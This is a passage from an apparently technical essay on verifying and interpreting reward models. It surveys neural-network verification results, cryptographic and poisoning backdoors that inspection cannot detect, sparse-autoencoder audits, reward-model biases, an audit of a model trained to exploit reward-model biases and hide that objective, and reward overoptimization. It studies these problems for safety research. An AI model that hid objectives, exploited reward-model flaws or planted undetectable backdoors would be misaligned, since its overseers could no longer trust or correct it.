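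This result concerns the worst case and does not rule out proofs about a particular reward model. One set of test networks at the 2026 verification competition consisted of 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved all of them. The competition also included networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, with 300 ReLU neurons each. Those neurons could be on or off in $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, each within about two minutes, because good bounds let them rule out most of the combinations without examining them.

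Language models are also harder to verify because of their architecture. In a relu network, once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then passes the results through an exponential. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the bounds on these operations but never makes the operations linear.

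### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best public record of what verifiers can do is their annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen verifiers took part, all on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

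The results below are the winner's on five kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
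| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers are the closest of these to a language model in design. They have two or three layers and three attention heads. The test's organisers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They classify small colour photographs into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. In each test case, every colour value in one photograph could change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which is too little for a person to notice. The verifier had 100 seconds to prove that no such change would alter the classification.

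Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these questions, but that result needs independent confirmation. The test's designers had removed most of the photographs with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the test may therefore not catch a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track.

The percentages in the table cannot be compared directly, because the tests differ in more than network size. The winner proved every property of VGGNet16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. This appears to contradict the idea that size is the obstacle, but VGGNet16 is built from relu neurons and other simple operations, with no attention. Its test also had only 18 questions, some of which let only one pixel change. The vision-transformer test contained only questions that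 a basic CROWN-like method could not answer.

The number of inputs that may vary also matters. One group of specially structured networks in the competition had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five verifiers settled every question about them. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input space into small pieces and bound the network's output on each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had a single hidden layer, and their experiment measured memory use, not whether the bounds could prove anything useful.

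Having few inputs also makes it possible to specify broader properties. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can state what the network should advise throughout a whole region of encounters. Most properties checked on image networks cover only small changes to one picture. A proof of such a property doesn't apply to other pictures, and a proof about slight variations on one response likewise wouldn't apply to new responses from the policy.

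### The verifier joins the trusted components

Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the verifier that produced it, so the verifier belongs in the trusted computing base. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Many verifiers also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step, so an output very close to the limit can fall on different sides of it in the proof and in the running program.

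Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, which would reduce how much of the verifier users have to trust. The software may also improve quickly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came close to the winner's score with no incorrect results, and its developers built it in two months using an AI coding tool. This makes it hard to predict confidently which networks will remain out of reach. Better software would help less with the many properties that are false. A faster verifier would only find the counterexamples sooner, and for the sentence classifiers these outnumber the proofs.

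### From pictures to text

The competition's image questions work because a small change to a picture's pixel values changes the picture only slightly. Text has no equivalent, since changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", and a sentence with the same meaning may share no words with the original. As with the rewording property, someone has to choose which changes count as harmless before a verifier can check anything.

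One option is to allow synonyms. If 20 words in a response each have five acceptable versions, there are $5^{20}$ combinations, or about 95 trillion. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids listing them by working with embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. For each position, it forms the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the synonyms. A proof that covers every point in these regions also covers every combination of synonyms.

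The regions also contain points that no text can produce, such as the point halfway between the embeddings of "quick" and "rapid". If the property fails only at such points, the verifier cannot prove it, even though no text a policy writes could trigger the failure. The method also requires each replacement to fill the same position as the original. Inserting a word moves every later token along by one, and a full paraphrase changes nearly everything, so regions built position by position cannot cover either change.

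Ladner and Althoff applied their method to language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, including GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They asked whether the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a model's layers behave like those layers. Current verifiers cannot carry a set of inputs through a whole model of this kind, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set for each layer from examples of the inputs that reach it. Each proof covers one layer, and the proofs do not combine into a statement about the model's final output. A reward model's score is a final output, so a guarantee about it would require carrying a set of inputs through the whole model.

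*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar limit. It certifies the behaviour of individual attention queries, which determine how one token draws on others, in early layers of the smaller GPT-2 models. When the input could change slightly, CROWN could certify only 0.2% of the queries in the first layer, and interval propagation 8.5%. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than interval propagation on small models, so results on them are a poor guide even to a model with 124 million parameters. A method designed for attention did far better, but its guarantees again cover only parts of the network.

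Some of the properties people would like to prove are also false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be right, and a reward model has no specification that defines which changes in score are mistakes.

### How large reward models are

The largest vision transformer in the competition's dedicated test has 76,000 parameters. The reward models mentioned earlier have 350 million to 70 billion, or about 4,600 to 920,000 times as many. Skywork-Reward-V2, a well-known family of open reward models from 2025, ranges from 0.6 billion to 8 billion. Developers who prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge may use an even larger one, and the companies that make the leading models often don't publish their size.

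Memory is part of the difficulty. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, while the winning verifier ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes. A verifier must also store its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin roughly halved peak memory per processor by spreading one shallow network over two processors, and a well-funded developer could spread a reward model over many more. But Vorobyov and Ilyushin also found that, in branch-and-bound, the adjustable values the verifier keeps for each neuron take up more memory than the weights. Extra hardware also does not tighten loose bounds, and each additional split can double the work.

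Developers could instead train the network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them and ran out of time on 2,994. For one task, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images for which the verifier could prove the answer correct and stable fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

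The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that any given network can be closely imitated by another network with tight interval bounds. However, the known construction probably needs a network whose size grows exponentially with the size of the input domain, which makes it impractical for a reward model that reads hundreds of tokens.

### Whether a judge can be much smaller than the policy

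A reward model might not need to be large, because checking a solution often takes less work than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number, but a short program can check a proposed pair by multiplying them and comparing the product with the original number. If judging answers were always like this, developers could shrink the reward model until a verifier could handle it, however large the policy became.

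Leike and colleagues base their case for reward models partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If the policy answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge design is safe, the judge has to analyse the bridge to grade the answer. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the policy must also explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

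Early practice fitted this assumption. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion, about 29 times its size. It chose the smaller reward model partly to save computing power and partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Yet 6 billion parameters is nearly 80,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the dedicated test. Judging may be easier than producing and still be far too hard for a network small enough to verify.

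How capable a language-model judge must be depends on whether it is given the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared such judges with human experts who had graded 1,200 answers to difficult questions, many about business and finance. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving them a reference written by an expert largely removed this problem.

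Giving the judge a reference answer makes sense for questions of fact. A judge that lacks accurate information about a tax rule cannot tell a correct explanation from a fluent mistake. With the right answer supplied, it only has to check whether the explanation agrees with it. In training, developers choose the prompts in advance and can pay experts to write references for them, so a weaker judge can still be useful. The method works less well for tasks with many good answers, such as essays, and it cannot reward a policy for improving on the expert.

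Even comparing an answer with a reference takes considerable language ability, unless the answer is a number, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. For example, the judge may have to recognise that "the contract is void" and "neither party has any obligation under the contract" can mean the same thing. A network with 76,000 parameters will not do that reliably for ordinary prose.

A learned judge could stay small if a separate model handled the language, as with the competition's two sentence classifiers. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. Each has only about 4,000 parameters because its input is not the sentence itself but 30 numbers derived from an embedding, which a much larger language model produces. The verifier's proofs cover only those numbers and the small network that processes them. If the larger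 model gives two opposite sentences nearly the same numbers, the classifier can't distinguish them, yet the proof still holds. The larger model is therefore also a trusted component, although no one has verified it.

Leike and colleagues propose instead that AI systems trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. This could let a judge assess work that it could not assess alone. But if the judge accepts the assistants' reports without checking them, the assistants also become trusted components. The arrangement reduces what people have to trust only if the assistants produce something the judge can check, such as a quotation it can look up or an input that crashes a program.

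A much simpler judge is enough when the verdict depends on a few well-defined facts, either because of the nature of the task or because of someone's earlier work. Such a judge can check whether an answer has the required format, a figure matches the reference or a schedule contains a clash, and it often need not be a neural network. It is not enough for a legal opinion on a new question or a medical answer without a reference, because judging these requires much of the knowledge that went into them. A smaller network has less room for that knowledge, and it also tends to lose accuracy sooner once training optimizes against its scores.

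## Opacity and what interpretability can show

Engineers can read a program even when they cannot prove it correct. Suppose a hand-written scoring function has a line that adds 0.01 points for every word. A reviewer could find it and work out that 200 words of padding earn 2 points on any question. Reviewers miss many faults, but somebody wrote each line for a reason, and reviewers can ask what it was.

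A reward model can have the same bias without any such line. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that longer answers tended to score higher in an older open reward model built on a network called DeBERTa. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the longer answer always scored higher. The preference lies in parameters that also contribute to the model's other judgements, and anyone who opens the weights file sees millions of unlabelled numbers.

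Interpretability research tries to explain how networks produce their outputs, either by studying their internal workings or by testing them on carefully chosen inputs. Whether it can replace code review depends on whether the goal is to find a fault or to rule one out. One clear example is enough to show that a reward model has a fault, but ruling one out requires a method that would have found it in any response the policy might write.

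### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

There is a mathematical limit on what inspection can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. On ordinary applications, the classifier performs as well as an honestly trained one.

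One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most of cryptography assumes, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A person who studied the weights might still notice the component that checks signatures, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

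Another construction remains undetectable even when the weights can be inspected, but only for certain simple networks. In the main example, the network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws the hidden weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden value, which reverses the decision. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

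If an efficient inspection tool passes 95% of honestly trained networks of this kind, it must also pass about 95% of the backdoored ones, since otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two. A tool that never passed a backdoored network would have to reject almost every honestly trained one as well. Better interpretability cannot change this unless the assumption about lattices is false.

The theorem requires a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, so it does not show that ordinary reward models contain backdoors. A developer who trains a reward model in-house can generate those numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because training normally adjusts all of a network's random starting weights, and they leave open whether a hidden backdoor of this kind would survive that. They also show that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without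 finding it. Averaging a classifier's output over slightly noisy copies of the input removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. This is harder to apply to text, where a small random change can alter the meaning.

Outsiders are more likely to tamper with a reward model through its preference labels, which developers often buy. An attacker could mislabel comparisons so that the model learns to reward a secret trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger planted only through labels cannot have the protection of a cryptographic secret. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a network that recognises the trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get one too. So a trigger too complex to learn from examples is also too complex to plant through labels. Kaneko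 extends the argument to poisoned preference data.

This is useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of inputs that set off the trigger. An auditor who does not know whether a trigger exists has no such examples. Kaneko treats detection as a separate problem.

### Splitting a score into features

If nobody planted anything in the model, the difficulty is understanding what training produced. A network passes information between its layers as lists of numbers called activations. Each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces 4,096 activations for every token. A single activation rarely matches a concept a person would recognise, because each one helps represent many concepts.

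A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the vector $b$ to make $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Researchers collect passages in which a feature is active, and a person or a language model proposes a name for what the passages have in common.

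Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such an encoder. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above it and gave each feature a weight. The score is then a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

There are 65,536 features for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and at most 192 are active for any response. One feature, which GPT-4o labeled "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801. Another, for harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. If both had a strength of 100 in some response, the first would add about 0.080 to the score and the second would subtract about 0.088.

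A developer who thinks a feature counts for too much can change its weight directly. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than a plausible name, because it shows that the feature affects the scores it should.

SARM's transparency did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, against 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model built on a Llama network of the same size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features contributed to the score. SARM did slightly worse than the Skywork model on factuality and safety, and much better on questions with several equally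 good answers. Fein and colleagues report that a later Skywork model has taken first place on the test.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) also uses autoencoder features but combines them differently. It selects 128 features that are more often active in preferred responses and 128 that are more often active in rejected ones. For each new response, it measures how strongly the activations point in each of these 256 directions and passes the results to a small neural network. When every reward model was trained on only about 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was the most accurate on a truthfulness test and beat most of the others on two safety tests. But because the small network has a hidden layer, the score is not a weighted sum of the features. A feature can raise the score of one response and lower the score of another, so a list of the features does not show how much each one affects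 the score.

### What the names leave out

SARM's score is a weighted sum of its features, but the features' names don't explain the whole score, because an unnamed feature can still have a weight. GPT-4o could name a feature only from passages in which it was active, and Zhang and colleagues report that some features are active so rarely that not all of them were interpretable.

Even the published feature names can mislead. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as relating to ethical considerations. The feature's sample passages include a warning about requesting sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A policy might therefore gain reward by ending every answer with that line, which the name does not suggest. Another feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, was active on a mild joke about sausages.

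A feature's name also does not explain how the network decides that the feature is present. In SARM, that decision depends on 16 layers with billions of parameters, which Zhang and colleagues kept training after they had frozen the encoder. A reviewer who sees "harmful actions and advice, −0.000877" is like a programmer who can see a call to a well-named function but cannot read the function's code.

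An autoencoder also does not capture everything in an existing reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced a reward model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In each of the first ten layers, this shifted the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The errors grew sharply in later layers, so the paper limited its edits to the first ten. In the earlier example, the two answers about the sky were only 1 point apart. The shifts may partly cancel when both answers go through the same procedure. These autoencoders were also trained on the original Llama model, so ones trained on the reward model itself might do better.

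Sun and colleagues wanted to remove a bias towards Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown and one without, and found ten features that were reliably more active when the markup was present. They then set those features to zero in six reward models and tested the models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The averages below come from their results for each model.

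| Comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has richer formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: the incorrect answer has richer formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The edit narrowed the accuracy gap between the easy and hard comparisons from 41.9 points to 29.5, with little loss of accuracy on the normal ones. If presentation no longer mattered, accuracy would be about the same in all three rows, but about 70% of the gap remained. The edited models still did little better than chance on the hard comparisons. Other differences in style, such as length, may explain some of the remaining gap.

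### Searches for biases

The most thorough search of any reward model used only the scores the models gave, without examining their internals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

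In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56. Near the bottom, "killers" scored −9.31, while "pathologist" and "blacks" both scored −9.25. The ten models often disagreed, even those from the same developer, and tended to overrate common words. Christian and colleagues suggest that low scores for some groups of people may be an unintended result of training models to avoid harmful text.

Because this method scores every single-token answer to a prompt, it can show that no other token scores above "LOVE". But the Gemma vocabulary allows 65 billion two-token answers to the same prompt, and about 17 quadrillion three-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimizer that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found more low-scoring references to identity groups, but it doesn't check every answer, so it can miss some. Even with a complete list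 of scores, someone must decide which are wrong. "Pathologist" plainly does not belong beside "killers", but few of the other 256,000 positions are so easy to judge.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied what a reward model learns from its training data. They used a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features, including eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature changed the reward by when the others stayed the same. Training on this dataset raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points. The effect of eloquence, which the dataset was not meant to teach, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so the trained model still rewarded it.

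After training, the reward model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with people before training and disagreed afterwards. Many of these disagreements may be due to errors in the labels. Where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed both times. The two models might share a mistake, though. Without a specification, we can't tell from the disagreement rate how often the reward model was wrong.

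Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent, for particular biases and then tried to remove each bias with a simple edit. For length, they took correct answers to maths problems in short and long versions and averaged the final-layer activations of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ of every new response:

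$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

For example, if $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $p$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Whatever the model represented along $p$ can no longer affect the score.

This edit reduced three of the biases. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced a penalty for admitting uncertainty, which had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". In three of the five models, it reduced a preference for answers in particular list positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three edits.

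The same treatment did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Edits that reduced this error either reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks, which suggests that the models represent deference and correctness in overlapping ways. Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models in the same category.

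It helps a developer to know which biases can be removed and which are stubborn, but this division only describes how one kind of edit affects biases that researchers already suspected. An edit can also help one model and harm another. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for stated confidence, the correlation between the confidence a model favoured and the correctness of its choice rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In several newer models, earlier efforts to stop rewarding length had produced a bias against long answers.

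In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read two responses and propose, in ordinary words, why a reward model preferred one. They did this to try to avoid starting from a list of suspected causes. An explanation might be that the reward model favours instructions broken into ordered steps. To test it, another language model adds such steps to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall.

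Across three reward models, the explanations passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance. Yet the same explanations predicted which response the reward model had preferred in 82% to 92% of cases. So an explanation can predict a preference well without identifying its cause. For example, if the preferred response has more steps and is also longer, "it has more steps" predicts the preference correctly even when only length affected the score. Some explanations may have failed the tests because the edits changed something else in the response.

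He et al. identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. One was a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence", which can make an answer look careful even when the number has no basis. A fixed list of suspected biases could easily omit this one, so the method can find faults that nobody thought to look for, but only if they affect the pairs examined.

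### An audit with a planted fault

None of these searches can show how many faults it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting a known fault in a language model. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong. Further training rewarded the language model for exploiting many of these biases, and it then also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. It had also learned to conceal its objective of exploiting these biases when questioned.

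Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to elicit behavior that would expose the objective.

The exercise is good evidence that access helps, though four teams are a small sample. It also differed from an audit of a reward model. The teams examined a policy that had learned about reward-model biases, and its training data described those biases in plain English. A reward model's training data contains only pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. The exercise also did not test how well investigators can recognise a model with no hidden objective, because the model they examined had one.

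### Whether partial understanding is enough

An optimist can reply that no form of review is complete and that partial understanding still raises confidence. This is correct, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a certain kind of serious fault, and an audit would find such a fault three times in four. If the audit finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the chance of a fault falls to

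$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5} = 0.2.$$

Fein and colleagues make a practical version of this argument when they present their edit as a correction worth using even if it does not fully remove a bias. Finding a fault is also useful because the developer can then act on it.

The calculation depends on the detection rate of three in four. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting faults and counting how many an audit finds, but they can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of. The rate for other kinds is unknown, so an audit that finds no faults might be very weak evidence that there are none. Missing even a rare fault can matter a lot, because training may still produce a policy that exploits it.

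To show that a reward model has no faults, an interpretability method would have to account for the whole score using features, define each feature precisely enough to check, and prove that each feature is active on exactly the responses that fit its definition. SARM already meets the first requirement, since no part of its score comes from outside the features. A person could review its 65,536 weights in about 1,100 hours at one minute each, or a little over half a working year. But the proof is far beyond current verifiers. Someone would also have to decide how many points each feature deserves, which would mean specifying what a good answer is.

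## What optimization does to a reward model's accuracy

The proof about seL4 covers every program that a user might run on the kernel, so an attacker who tries a billion programs is no closer to breaking a proved property than one who tries ten. A reward model lacks this protection because its measured accuracy is an average over a particular set of responses. The policy or a similar model usually wrote those responses before training, and training moves the policy away from them.

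### How selection favours errors

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we pick an answer at random, the error is zero on average. If we draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55. Because quality and error have the same variance, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen answer has an average true quality of only about 1.77 and an average error of the same size. A perfect reward model would have chosen an answer with an average quality of about 2.5.

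In general, when quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Reducing the variance of the error to 0.25 would raise the share of the score that reflects quality from 50% to 80%, but the winner would still be overrated. This overrating is one form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

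In this example, selecting from more answers raises both the quality of the chosen answer and the reward model's overestimate of it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would have an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to show that independent error cannot explain a fall in true quality. For quality to fall, the reward model has to become less accurate as the answers change.

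Length is a simple example. If people who know more about a subject tend to write more, longer answers in the training data will usually be better, and the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, which adds no information and eventually makes them worse. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

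### The overoptimization curve

Measuring how true quality changes during optimization takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

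They optimized using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method moved the output distribution by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats when $n = 1{,}000$.

With the starting policy's average reward set to zero, the true reward closely followed these curves:

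$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means optimization brings faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains run out sooner. Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$. It then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is good evidence that the formula was not just fitted to the earlier results.

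With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the slope of the curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$. This corresponds to 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 responses.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
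| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. Beyond 1,400, adding more makes the chosen answer slightly worse on average, but its proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

For reinforcement learning, the slope reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats when $\beta$ is 0.5 and at about 20 nats when $\beta$ is 0.4. A developer who wanted to stop at the peak would therefore need a precise estimate of $\beta$, which requires measuring the true reward.

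Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, but $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so true reward peaked later and at a higher value. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved true reward substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

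Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The two policies' true rewards peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. It gained less from optimization, partly because it started with a higher true reward.

The gold model defines the true reward in these experiments, so the curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels. They don't measure how far those labels depart from what people want, which would also matter if the labels came from humans.

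### Newer measurements

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The pattern occurs even in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the preference comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model to score its outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

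Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move at most $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

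$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A policy that moves $K$ nats from its starting distribution cannot raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about any other response. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so choosing the best of the suitable responses gains at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$.

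Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons. The data then limit the gain to about 3.9, and moving the policy beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.4.

The formula predicts that gains level off, but not that they turn into losses. In the model, an ideal proxy would give each response its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response unlike any in the data would get an average score. The true reward would then never fall as the proxy score rose. Real reward models instead extrapolate to unfamiliar responses, sometimes wrongly.

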